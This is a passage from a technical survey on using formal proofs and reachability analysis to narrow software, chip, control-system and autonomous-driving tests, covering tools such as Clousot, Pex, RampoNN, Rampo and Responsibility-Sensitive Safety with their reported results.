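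Their example is a method that adds a deposit to a bank balance. It sends deposits of zero or less, or above 50,000, to a review. It adds any other deposit to the balance and suggests an investment if the new balance exceeds 10,000. The specification is that the balance never falls. Clousot proves this on the assumption that the addition does not overflow. If the balance is 2,147,480,000, however, adding 50,000 causes an overflow, and the new balance is a large negative number.

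The researchers' tool calls the assumption *a* and marks the specification as verified if *a* holds. It then adds instructions that end a test as soon as *a* is certain to hold for the rest of the run. A test that enters the review branch stops immediately, because that branch contains no addition. In the other branch, a test stops just before the addition unless the sum will overflow, so only the failing case is left to test.

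The test generator was Pex, which runs a program on one input, records the choice at each branch as a formula and uses a solver to find an input that takes a different path. When an added instruction ends a test, Pex also skips the other tests that would begin in the same way and satisfy the same assumption. The instruction therefore has to come early in the run. An earlier version placed it only at the specification, after the program had done all the work. For the 101 C# methods in the experiment, that version produced 637 tests, the same number as Pex without any information from Clousot.

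Moving the instructions earlier reduced the total by 19%, to 515 tests. Christakis and colleagues also tried a combined version that first looks for runs in which all the assumptions behind the remaining checks are false. The table compares it with the earlier version.

| | Earlier version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of runs already fully verified | 301 | 175 |
| Tests of other runs, no failure | 191 | 210 |
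| Tests of other runs, failure | 145 | 150 |
| Testing time for 72 comparable methods | 210 s | 100 s |

The 72 methods are those for which every version produced the same number of useful tests. The times exclude Clousot's own analysis, which took 1.9 seconds per method on average. For 72 methods that is about 137 seconds, more than the 110 seconds saved. The technique therefore saves time only for a team that would run Clousot anyway, which the researchers assume.

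For some methods, testing took longer than before because the added conditions gave the solver harder problems. The five extra failing tests may not all be real bugs, since Pex tests each method in isolation and can choose inputs that the full program would never pass to it.

The researchers criticise earlier tools, such as DyTa and Check 'n' Crash, for treating every check without a warning as proved. These tools can therefore skip runs in which an assumption fails. For the braking car, avoiding this mistake means storing the assumed deceleration of 6 m/s² with the proven region, so that the tester skips dry roads but not slippery ones.

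### Leaving out what other tests have covered

A tester can also give the next tool the results of earlier tests instead of proofs. *Conditional Testing* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2019) gives the example of a program that takes one branch if its input is 161 and a second branch for any other integer. A random tester covers the second branch almost at once but would need billions of attempts to hit 161. The reducer removes the covered branch, and a slower tool that solves equations then finds the remaining input.

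The evaluation used 1,720 programs. In ten reported examples, sharing information about covered branches between testing tools raised branch coverage by 1 to 5 percentage points. In another ten, adding a verifier to the testing tools raised coverage by about 56 points, for instance from 5.7% to 62.0%. Both sets are selected examples, but they suggest that the choice of tools can affect coverage much more than skipping branches that are already covered.

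Covering a branch is also weaker than proving it safe. One test shows that the program can reach the branch, but another input may still cause a failure there. The method suits a tester who wants to reach every part of a program, but a tester looking for rare failures would need a proof before skipping a branch.

In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation (Empirical Evaluation)*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz run a test generator and a verifier side by side on the whole program instead of dividing the work between them. They stop when either tool finds an error, and they report that adding test generators can considerably increase the number of bugs found. Running both tools on the whole program repeats some work, but it prevents the tester from skipping code because of a faulty proof.

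### Removing unreachable targets on two chip designs

Chip engineers simulate a design before manufacture and keep a list of situations that the tests should produce at least once, such as a certain encryption mode with a certain key length. Random simulation covers most of the list, but the last few situations can be very hard to produce. Some are impossible, and engineers can waste a lot of time trying to produce them.

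In *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used proofs to remove impossible targets from two open-source designs, an encryption block and a source of random numbers. They started from 3,000 ordinary random simulations of the encryption block and 10,000 of the random-number source. Then they ran 20 simulations guided by Bayesian optimisation, checked the remaining targets with a formal tool and ran 20 more guided simulations.

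| Targets | Encryption block | Random-number source |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 271 | 2,277 |
| Reached by the initial random simulations | 227 | 2,075 |
| Added by the first guided search | 14 | 42 |
| Left for the formal tool | 30 | 160 |
| Proved unreachable and removed | 2 | 10 |
| Shown to be reachable | 22 | 94 |
| Inconclusive and kept | 6 | 56 |
| Added by the second guided search | 20 | 93 |

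The researchers kept a target on the list if the formal tool ran out of time or had searched only up to a limited number of steps. They also loosened groups of assumptions about how the rest of the chip behaves and confirmed that all 12 proofs still held. They report coverage both with and without the removed targets, so that the effect of shortening the list is not mistaken for extra test results. For the encryption block, final coverage was 96.3% of the full list and 97.0% of the shortened one.

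The second search added more targets than the first, but removing 12 impossible ones is unlikely to be the main reason. If the search had divided its 20 simulations evenly among the remaining targets, only about 1.3 simulations would have gone to impossible targets on either chip. Also, 17 of the 20 hits on the encryption block and 76 of the 93 on the random-number source were targets that the simulation was not aiming for.

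When a target was reachable, the formal tool also produced an example of how to reach it, which the search used to choose and score simulations. When the researchers dropped the formal result from the scoring, hits on the random-number source fell from 93 to 74, while hits on the encryption block rose from 20 to 21. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues did not run an ordinary second search after the same removal, and they say their results do not separate the effects of grouping targets by difficulty, choosing a search strategy for each group, and the search itself.

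By a rough estimate, removal alone would have saved less time over 20 simulations than the formal checks took. At the median time per query, the checks took about 6 minutes for the encryption block and 51 minutes for the random-number source. An average simulation took about 2.5 and 12 minutes respectively, so avoiding 1.3 simulations would have saved about 3 and 16 minutes. Removal alone could save more time than the checks take in a longer campaign, or if it stops an engineer from spending days on an impossible target.

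Removing a target this way is also safer than cutting code, because it removes a goal without excluding any inputs. If a proof were wrong, a simulation aimed at another target could still reach the removed one, and the simulator's coverage record would reveal the mistake.

### Why software is the favourable case

This approach suits software and chip designs because the proof and the test can be about the same object. Czech and colleagues could prove that cutting paths never removes an unsafe one because the verifier, the reducer and the test generator all work from the same program text. The chip researchers used the same design files for the formal tool and the simulator. For a car, the proof is about equations for the brakes and tyres, and no comparable theorem connects those equations to the car on the road.

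Some mismatch remains even in software, as the overflow examples show, but engineers can list much of it. Christakis and colleagues compiled a list of Clousot's assumptions by reading publications, testing the tool extensively and questioning its designers. They then recorded all but a few of these assumptions automatically. The exceptions included assumptions about calls to code the analyser could not reach. Seshia and colleagues doubt that such a list is possible for city traffic.

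Vehicles suit this approach better than software in one respect, because each test avoided saves more time. KLEE needed about a second to test most of the programs in the 2015 study, whereas a single driving simulation may take ten seconds or much longer.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about software used to take experts years. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. It also describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem in which an AI agent writes the proofs and a separate program checks every step. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but people do not need to read it because the checker accepts only valid steps.

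OSS-Verify has covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and uncovered hundreds of bugs. When the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the repaired version. If proofs take less effort, removing proved cases from testing could become worthwhile for many more programs.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers wrote to feed random data to a library. The theorem is that the harness doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Most harnesses use the library in only one way, so the theorem covers only that use.

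Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and the proof that the harness never crashes is correct. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library. A tester who knew that the proof covers a single read would start by reading twice, instead of skipping the whole library as "verified" and missing the bug.

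Their solution is a harness that accepts any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof about it applies to every program that uses the library correctly. To build one, AI agents extract the rules for using the library from its code and documentation. One agent writes the harness, another uses temporal logic to state the rules about call order, and the researchers check the result by hand. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. These harnesses are harder to prove because the proof has to cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

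For a driving system, the equivalent of a legal sequence of calls to a library is everything that other road users might do. A library's developers can declare some uses illegal and leave them out of the proof, but a driving system must also handle drivers who break the rules.

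## Experiments on control programs: reachability analysis before search

A controller's software runs in a loop, and a fault may appear only after many steps. A program that regulates a water tank can produce a reasonable output at every step and still let the level slowly rise too high. To rule out such cases from a search, a proof has to cover how the water level changes as well as what the code does. *RampoNN* appears to be the most direct published test of this approach on physical systems.

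### Grouping a program's paths

At each step, a control program reads the sensors, takes one of its k branches and sends a command to the machine. Over H steps it can follow k^H sequences of branches, or paths. The engine controller in the experiments has four branches, so ten steps allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. RampoNN is meant to list every path that can lead to a violation, which is harder than finding one.

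RampoNN first uses a solver to find the smallest and largest command that each branch can send. For example, one branch of the tank controller handles water levels between 5 and 7 and opens the inlet at a rate of (7 − level)/2, so its command lies between 0 and 1. RampoNN then keeps only this range, which includes every command the branch can send but also some that it would not send at a given water level.

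RampoNN then arranges the paths in a tree. The group [1] contains every path that starts with branch 1, and [1, 0] contains those that continue with branch 0. For each group, the program calculates a lower and an upper bound on robustness, widens them to allow for errors in its model of the physics, and assigns a label:

- Safe, if both bounds are above zero. The program removes the whole group.
- Unsafe, if both bounds are below zero, so that every run in the group violates the specification.
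- Uncertain, if zero lies between the bounds. The program splits the group by the next branch and repeats the calculation.

It also removes branches that the machine cannot reach, such as the one for a full tank when the level cannot yet have risen that far. The paths that are still uncertain at the last step go to the falsification tool S-TaLiRo, which searches them for an actual violation.

The tank's level must stay at or below 8. Suppose the calculation shows that the level in some group never exceeds 7.5, and the allowance for model error is 0.2. The lower bound on robustness is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the group is safe. If a cruder calculation shows only that the level stays below 8.4, the lower bound is −0.6 and the group is uncertain, even though the tank's behavior hasn't changed.

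The paper's small example has three branches and three steps, which makes 27 paths. Group [0] is safe, so the program removes its nine paths. Group [1] is uncertain, so the program splits it into [1, 0], [1, 1] and [1, 2]. Group [1, 0] is safe, which removes three more paths. The other two are uncertain, so the program checks their six paths individually. The printed example leaves out the check of group [2], but even if all nine of its paths stayed uncertain, the two safe labels would have removed 12 of the 27 paths.

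The researchers describe the amount of work as growing only in proportion to H. But the full tree still has k^H endpoints, so the saving depends on how early the program can label groups safe. For the engine controller, a safe label at the first step removes 262,144 paths, while a safe label at the tenth step removes only one.

### Tight and loose bounds

The bounds come from two neural networks joined in sequence. The first is a surrogate model of the physics, trained on simulations, that predicts the next state from the current state and the command. The second computes robustness and needs no training, because RampoNN builds it from the minimums and maximums in the specification. RampoNN passes a set of states and commands through both networks and gets an interval for the robustness.

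Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. An exact calculation has to treat two cases for each unit whose input could have either sign, so 50 such units can require up to 2⁵⁰ cases. Practical tools enclose all the cases in a simpler shape, which can include values the network can't output, and this excess grows from layer to layer. RampoNN's networks instead use Bernstein polynomials, which can be bounded without separating cases. On its interval, such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, so one with coefficients 2, 3 and 5 stays between 2 and 5.

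The researchers measured how loose the bounds were by drawing about ten million random samples and comparing the box they filled with the calculated box. In the table, "excess" is the extra volume of the calculated box, so 100% means it has twice the volume of the sampled one. "Error" is the surrogate's mean squared error on test data.

| System and network | ReLU error | ReLU excess | Bernstein error | Bernstein excess |
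|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, 3 layers of 128 units | 0.6161 | 324% | 0.0254 | 88% |
| Tank, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.6946 | 21,927% | 0.0249 | 150% |
| Engine, 3 layers of 256 | 0.3194 | 293% | 0.2478 | 135% |
| Engine, 4 layers of 2,048 | 0.1434 | 847,053% | 0.0014 | 1,691% |
| Engine, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.4374 | 1,870,008% | 0.0014 | 1,901% |

The paper's text gives the excess for the largest Bernstein engine network as "19.0082%", but its table gives 1,900.82%, which matches the volumes listed there. The box is therefore about 20 times too large. That is still far better than the ReLU network with the same layers, whose box is about 18,700 times too large.

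For the smallest engine networks, the two types differ much less. Tight bounds also come with larger errors. The Bernstein engine network with an excess of 135% has an error about 177 times that of the most accurate ones. The tester has to choose between a surrogate that follows the engine closely and one that is easy to bound.

Looseness also builds up over time, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. If every step made an interval 50% too wide and these factors multiplied, the interval would be about 58 times as wide as it should be after ten steps.

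### Search results on a tank and an engine

The main experiment used the tank and engine controllers, with H from 2 to 10 and a limit of three hours per run. The engine's specification is that for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 100 mph or the engine stays below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The researchers compared RampoNN with three other methods:

- S-TaLiRo alone, which searched the paths without any pruning.
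- Rampo, the method that Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry presented in *Rampo* (2024), which narrows the search without neural networks.
- A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks.

RampoNN found the most violating paths, and no other method found the violations deep in the engine's tree at H = 10. According to the abstract, it reduced search time by up to 98.27%, about a 58-fold speedup, but the baseline isn't named there. RampoNN starts with an already trained surrogate, so the times presumably exclude the training and the simulations it required.

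The ReLU version labelled almost every group uncertain, so it pruned almost nothing and ran out of time without finding any violations. This is the most informative result in the paper, because the tree and the falsification tool were the same as in RampoNN. It shows that a valid bound can be too loose to narrow a search.

It is less clear how much the result counts against ReLU networks in general. The researchers say they used the best-performing ReLU network they could find. If they judged performance by error, their engine network was the one with an error of 0.1434, whose box was about 8,500 times too large. A small ReLU network with an excess of 293% might have pruned more, but it would have been a less accurate model.

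The comparison also puts S-TaLiRo alone at a disadvantage, because it had three hours to search more than a million paths, or about a hundredth of a second per path. A tester who wanted only one violation would run S-TaLiRo on the whole system and let its optimiser choose the inputs, as in the competition described earlier.

A second experiment followed a developer through three versions of the engine controller, each with ten steps. The first version had one branch, and RampoNN found a violation in 0.667 minutes. The second added a "safety mode" above 80 mph. RampoNN took 1.07 minutes to find a new violation, in which the program takes the ordinary branch four times and then the safety branch six times. The third had four branches, and after 17 minutes RampoNN reported no violations. From the second version to the third, the number of paths rose about 1,000-fold, from 1,024 to 1,048,576,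 but the time rose only 16-fold, so pruning did hold back the exponential growth on this example.

However, the clean result for the third version is hard to accept, because its code is the same as the engine benchmark's in the main experiment, where RampoNN reported deep violations over the same ten steps. Unless the two experiments used different starting conditions, one of the results is wrong or the final search missed violations.

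### Rampo's refinement loop

Rampo analyses compiled code, so it also works on old or proprietary controllers for which nobody has the source. Like its successor, it starts by calculating the range of commands for each branch. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Treat all paths as one group, in which the command at each step can take any value between the lowest and highest that any branch can send. Ask S-TaLiRo for a violation.
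2. If S-TaLiRo finds one, work out which branch the program would take in each state of that run. This gives a suspect path.
3. Restrict the commands to the ranges of that path's branches and search again. If a violation remains, rerun the search with the real control program to confirm it.
4. If no violation remains, drop the path, allow any branch at its last step and search again. Continue to free earlier steps until a violation appears.
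5. Look for new suspects among the paths not yet explored.

A faster variant frees half of the steps at once and then adjusts, as in a binary search. It took about half as long on average when the researchers varied H.

Rampo discards a group when S-TaLiRo fails to find a violation in it. This doesn't prove the group is safe, because S-TaLiRo's random search can miss violations, and each extra call is another chance to discard a dangerous group. RampoNN discards a group only when the bounds exclude a violation, which is much closer to the original proposal. This difference may explain why Rampo finished the whole engine tree but found fewer violations.

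Tsujio and colleagues first tested Rampo on a simulated drone that moves only up and down and must stay below a height of 0.98. Rampo made 50 calls to S-TaLiRo and found 14 violating paths in 191 seconds. S-TaLiRo alone, started 50 times from different random seeds, found nine of them in 147 seconds. Rampo therefore found about 4.4 paths per minute, roughly 20% more than S-TaLiRo's rate of about 3.7.

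The paper's headline speedup is much larger, at 3-fold to 98-fold for the same number of violations. The baseline in that experiment divided the starting states into a grid and ran S-TaLiRo in every cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which the researchers raised from one to ten. Much of the speedup therefore reflects how slow the baseline was.

### What "sound" means here

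*RampoNN* describes its pruning as sound, meaning that it never removes a path that can lead to a violation. However, the bounds apply to the surrogate. The real state after one step is the surrogate's prediction plus an error, and the method assumes it is given an upper limit on this error.

If the limit is too low, pruning can hide failures. In the tank example above, the calculated level was at most 7.5 and the allowance was 0.2. If the surrogate can be wrong by 0.6, the real level may reach 8.1, so the group labelled safe may contain a violation. Violations that S-TaLiRo reports are more reliable because it searches the original system, not the surrogate. Errors in the surrogate can therefore hide real failures but cannot produce false ones. In the earlier bound on the overall failure rate, these errors raise δ, which further searches of the uncertain paths cannot reduce.

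The limit is also hard to establish. The mean squared errors in the table are averages, so they give little information about the worst case. If a tester checks N random inputs and the error stays within the limit each time, the tester can conclude from the 3/N rule only that, at 95% confidence, at most about 3/N of inputs exceed it, and the rare failures may be among those inputs.

Errors also add up. If each step adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the prediction is off by 1.0 after ten steps, or by about 2.6 if the machine also magnifies any difference by 20% per step. RampoNN's published formula widens the robustness bounds by the error limit once, which is enough only if that limit covers the error accumulated over the whole run.

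The robustness network also introduces error, since a smooth polynomial cannot exactly reproduce a maximum. The engine's specification contains an "or", whose robustness is the larger of two values. Suppose the difference between these values can range from −100 to 100, and in one run both are −10, so the run violates the specification. RampoNN's formula with a polynomial of degree 4 gives 8.75 instead of −10, and the run appears safe. The loose bounds may cover this error in practice, but the stated allowance covers only errors in the physics. For an "and" or an "always", the same approximation makes the robustness too low, which is harmless apart from the extra searching.

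RampoNN's definition of the problem also assumes that the program reads the machine's true state. In experiments without sensor errors, Rampo found one violating path in the engine controller. When Tsujio and colleagues let an attacker change the readings of both vehicle speed and engine speed by up to 2%, Rampo found another, because a slightly wrong reading sent the program into a different branch. A method that removes branches as unreachable has to include such errors in its bounds, or it may remove the branch that a faulty sensor would trigger.

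A tester could audit the removed paths in the way described earlier for proven regions. This would be easy at H = 2, because the four-branch controllers then have only 16 paths, and the tester could search them all thoroughly to see whether any removed path contains a violation. The main experiment counted the violations that each method found, which does not show how many the pruning hid.

Both benchmarks are small. The tank has one state variable, and the engine surrogate has three inputs and two outputs. Each controller has four branches, and its command depends only on the current state. A controller that remembers earlier readings needs extra state variables, which make the bounds harder to compute. With many more branches and steps, the method would have to remove nearly all paths in the first few steps. The results support pruning for short control programs with an accurate physical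 model. They give little indication of how pruning would perform on a driving system that handles camera images and other road users.

### Other ways to narrow the search

Researchers had used reachability analysis in falsification before RampoNN. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) used it to add linear constraints on the system's states to the optimiser's problem. These constraints shrank the search space, which made the search faster and let it find violations in more of the benchmark problems.

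Other methods use a surrogate to look for failures, not to rule them out. In *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) fit a linear model to simulation data, compute the states the model can reach and combine them with the specification. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the system. With the network, they apply tools that search neural networks for failures; with the tree, they use its structure to direct the search. A wrong surrogate may waste simulations on harmless scenarios, but it does not produce a false proof that a region is safe.

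*Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) comes closer to the program slicing in the previous section. Its method keeps only the control modes that can affect the property under test and replaces the physics of those modes with cheaper models. In its example, a drone should release a parachute when its battery is critically low, but a flaw in the code blocks the release outside a certain range of altitudes. A tester looking for this flaw can leave out modes that don't affect the parachute, even if those modes are unsafe, as long as the tester is right that they are irrelevant.

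### Learned policies

Many robots use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, usually a neural network that maps the current state to an action. Such a policy has no short list of branches to sort into a tree. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) says the most mature verification tools check a single step, testing whether the policy could choose an unsafe action in a given state. A single-step check is not enough to rule out a whole scenario. A tool might prove that a car always brakes for an obstacle within 40 m, but the braking car needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it can obey this rule at every step and still crash.

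Model checking can cover whole runs, but it works on a discrete model of the system (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build a finite model from recorded runs. They group similar states, estimate how often the policy moves from one group to another, and label each group safe or unsafe with a "risk critic", a neural network that predicts future safety costs. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy's probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group meets a required minimum.

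If Storm finds no violation, Le and colleagues start new simulations from the states with the highest estimated risk, without removing anything from the search. They steer these simulations toward states that the recorded data barely cover. When a state appears too similar to the recorded data, the program changes it in the direction that makes the policy's predictions of its own reward least consistent. It flags a violation when the risk critic's estimate passes a threshold.

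The tests included two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, with 100 simulated runs for each search. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search flagged 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. The researchers then added a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in either task, so removing everything it cleared would have left nothing to search. The search still flagged 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

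These counts are of unconfirmed collisions flagged by the risk critic, which can be wrong. The search also alters states directly, so it may put the policy in situations the policy would never reach by itself. Still, there are good reasons to distrust Storm's clean result. The property allows some failures. If the required probability is 95%, as in one of the paper's examples, a policy could fail in one run in 20 and still pass.

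The finite model may also misrepresent the policy. Its action matched the policy's in just over 83% of the grouped states in Navigation2, 51% in Maze, and only 37% in a third task, insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic patient. When the researchers grouped states with a standard clustering method instead, the actions matched less often in every task, and the policy looked safer because Storm found only two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other two tasks.

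Le and colleagues also prove that the combined method misses an existing violation with at most a small chosen probability. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the finite model or starts in a group flagged as risky. It also assumes that the risk critic is accurate to within a fixed error in every state and that the program reliably recognises unfamiliar states. Finally, it assumes that the search reaches the dangerous states once the program has marked them for exploration, which 100 runs cannot ensure.

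The risk estimates did better at choosing where to start. The search flagged its first violation in the first run on all three tasks, while a search guided only by unfamiliarity needed up to six runs. DRLFuzz, an existing tool that mutates risky states without considering how familiar they are, needed only one or two. It also flagged more violations in the insulin task (100), although they were much closer to the recorded data.

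## Experiments on driving systems: guarantees as a guide to tests

Nobody can model every image a camera-based driving system may receive. Even at 1,000 by 600 pixels, there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images. Researchers have mostly used formal models to decide where to test these systems, and only occasionally what not to test.

### Testing the classifier only where it matters

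Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested an automatic emergency brake that relies partly on a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images. Their procedure keeps pictures out of most of the search:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the combinations of speed and distance at which the car meets the specification.
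2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find them again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. This leaves the region of uncertainty, where the car is safe if perception works and unsafe if it fails.
4. Look for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, using only pictures that match scenarios in this region.
5. Simulate the complete car with those pictures. If it doesn't crash, update the region and repeat.

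The first two steps need no pictures, because the tester already knows what the imaginary classifiers will output. In the braking example, the subtraction leaves the middle strip, which is 18% of the rectangle.

The simulated car drove at up to 40 mph toward a stationary car up to 60 m away. Its radar had a range of 30 m, so the image classifier mattered only beyond that distance. Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran the classifier AlexNet on 1,000 such pictures and interpolated between the results to map its mistakes. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

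They then combined scenarios from the region of uncertainty with pictures from the weak parts of the map. Robustness here is the smallest gap to the other car, in metres, so a negative value means a crash.

| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |

The classifier also made a mistake in the last three tests, but the car stopped in time. Step 2 assumes a classifier that stays wrong, so a brief mistake inside the region does not necessarily cause a crash. In the 27 mph test, moving the other car to the side of the road changed the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09. The speed and distance were the same, so the different outcome was due to the change in the picture.

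A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car only 4.88 m away. This would count as a fault in a test of the classifier alone, but at that distance the brake uses the radar instead of the classifier.

Dreossi and colleagues approximated the "safe" sets in the first two steps by simulating sample scenarios with Breach. They did not prove the sets safe, so a set could contain a small dangerous patch that fell between the samples. They suggest that a verifier able to prove the two idealised systems safe could turn the method into a form of verification, but leave this to future work.

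Such a proof would also have to show that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case. If a controller restarts a confirmation delay whenever the classifier changes its answer, it might brake later with a flickering classifier than with one that never reports anything, where braking depends on the radar alone. The experiment didn't include a search of the whole space for comparison, so it doesn't measure how many simulations the subtraction saves.

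### Starting from states that some controller can handle

A car that crashes even with perfect perception may have a bad controller, or it may have been in a state where no controller could have prevented the crash. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, separate these cases by calculating a controlled invariant set of safe states. From every state in this set, some control action keeps the car in the set at the next step, for any disturbance within stated limits. If the car starts in the set, a controller that always picks such an action keeps it safe indefinitely.

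For a car that can brake at 6 m/s² without delay, the set contains every state with a distance above v²/12. At 20 m/s, its edge is at 33.3 m. If the braking car from the earlier examples starts at 35 m, its half-second delay makes it hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. A car that brakes at once stops 1.7 m short, so the crash is avoidable and the delay causes it. Starting tests at the edge of the set gives scenarios that are difficult but in which a crash can still be avoided.

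The calculation proves that a safe controller exists, but the controller under test may be a different one. A tester therefore still has to test scenarios inside the set, but can skip those outside it, where a crash may not be evidence of a fault in the controller.

Chou and colleagues choose disturbances by solving the opposing game, in which the car ahead tries to force a violation. They work backwards from the set of unsafe states, adding every state from which the car ahead has a move that leads into the set whatever the tested car does, then repeat this with the enlarged set. If a mistake by the tested controller brings the system into the final set, the car ahead has a sequence of moves that forces a violation. Outside that set, a simpler rule pushes the system toward the limits of the safe states.

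The researchers applied this to cruise control. The tested car had to stay at least 4 m and 1.7 seconds behind a car that could slow at up to 0.97 m/s². They tested several simple controllers, some predictive controllers that plan multiple steps ahead, and open-source driving software from Comma AI. The table gives the share of tests from the edge of the set that violated any part of the specification, and the share that ended in a crash when the car ahead braked as hard as allowed.

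| Controller | Constant speed ahead | Opposing game | Maximum braking ahead | Crashes, maximum braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, low gain | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, high gain | 16% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Predictive, 20 steps | 14% | 15% | 29% | 13% |
| Comma AI | 44% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

The game was no better than making the car ahead brake hard. For all nine controllers that the researchers designed themselves, maximum braking caused more crashes than the game did when tests started at the edge of the set. Starting at the edge raised Comma AI's violations at constant speed from 15% to 44%, but some simple controllers failed more often from inside the set. Chou and colleagues explain that starting at the edge reveals mistakes made in the first moments of a test, while a car ahead that keeps slowing causes trouble later, wherever the test begins.

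In the lane-keeping tests, the disturbance was the curvature of the road. A predictive controller that looked two steps ahead never left its lane on a straight road, but left it in every test with curves chosen by the game and the simpler rule. After the researchers changed one equation in Comma AI's code to suit their simulation, the software left the lane in 3.8% of tests with such curves when it started at the edge. The original version left the lane every time, so the connection between the software and the simplified car model may have caused many of its failures.

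In 100 attempts of up to 100 simulations each, S-TaLiRo found a cruise-control violation by Comma AI 68 times. Of these violations, 51 started inside the invariant set; the other 17 started outside it and may have been unavoidable. When S-TaLiRo started at the edge of the set, it found 58 violations, all avoidable. For the six simple controllers, however, edge starts raised the number of avoidable violations for two and lowered it for four. The set was mainly useful for identifying which violations were avoidable, rather than for finding more of them.

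Like any formal guarantee, avoidability depends on the model, and the model's equations must be simple enough for the set calculation. The cruise-control model has three state variables and the lane-keeping model has four, far fewer than a model of a busy street would need.

### Crashes for which the car is responsible

With several other cars on the road, it is harder to calculate whether a collision can be avoided, and the more legal question of whether the car is to blame may be easier to answer. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, defines safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. Under RSS, a car that follows the rules is not to blame for a collision.

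For two cars driving in the same direction, the rear car's safe distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ and must then brake at b or more, while the front car may brake at up to B. If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 m while reacting and 36.75 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m before it stops, so the safe distance is 22 m.

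*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) expresses these rules, and similar ones for sideways distance, in signal temporal logic. A situation is dangerous only when the distances are unsafe both along and across the road. The tested car must then limit its acceleration during the reaction time and brake at the required rate until the situation is safe again. The formula constrains only the tested car, so the other cars can behave almost arbitrarily without every crash being counted as the tested car's failure.

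The tests ran on a simulated highway with two other cars that manoeuvred at random. *Testing “it” in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023) gives the results. The last column below is calculated from his rounded figures.

| Target of the search | Tests | Collisions | RSS violations | Share of collisions without an RSS violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 23% | 65% |
| Collisions | 1,000 | 98% | 60% | 41% |
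| RSS violations | 350 | 85% | 16% | 82% |

It was useful to check after each test whether the car had followed the RSS rules. In the unguided tests, the car had followed them in about 390 of the 600 collisions, so engineers could set those aside. In another 19 tests, the car broke the rules without colliding, a dangerous mistake that a collision check would have missed.

Using the rules to guide the search worked less well. The search for RSS violations found them in 16% of tests, compared with 23% without guidance. One possible reason is the scale problem described earlier, since the formula combines distances, speeds and accelerations. Fainekos describes this search's scenarios as more relevant, but the percentages don't support that. The search for collisions found far more violations of both kinds.

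The two filters also differ in what they check, since a controlled invariant set shows whether the car could have avoided a crash and RSS shows whether it broke a rule. A car might follow every rule and still hit someone it could have steered around, and a tester who discards all blameless crashes would miss that weakness.

### Critical gaps for merging and changing lanes

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculate the smallest gaps in which a car can safely merge, change lanes or cross a junction, and test near those values. They first find out how each driving system brakes and accelerates. For Baidu's Apollo, they derive this from the limits in its software.

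Suppose Apollo approaches a main road at 10 m/s. It needs 17.3 m to stop, so the test starts at that distance from the merging point, where Apollo has its last chance to decide to wait. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the main road in 1.6 s. A car on that road at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers 35.6 m in this time and needs another 59.5 m to brake. The critical gap is therefore 95.1 m. A similar calculation gives 21.8 m for the space Apollo needs behind the next car on the main road.

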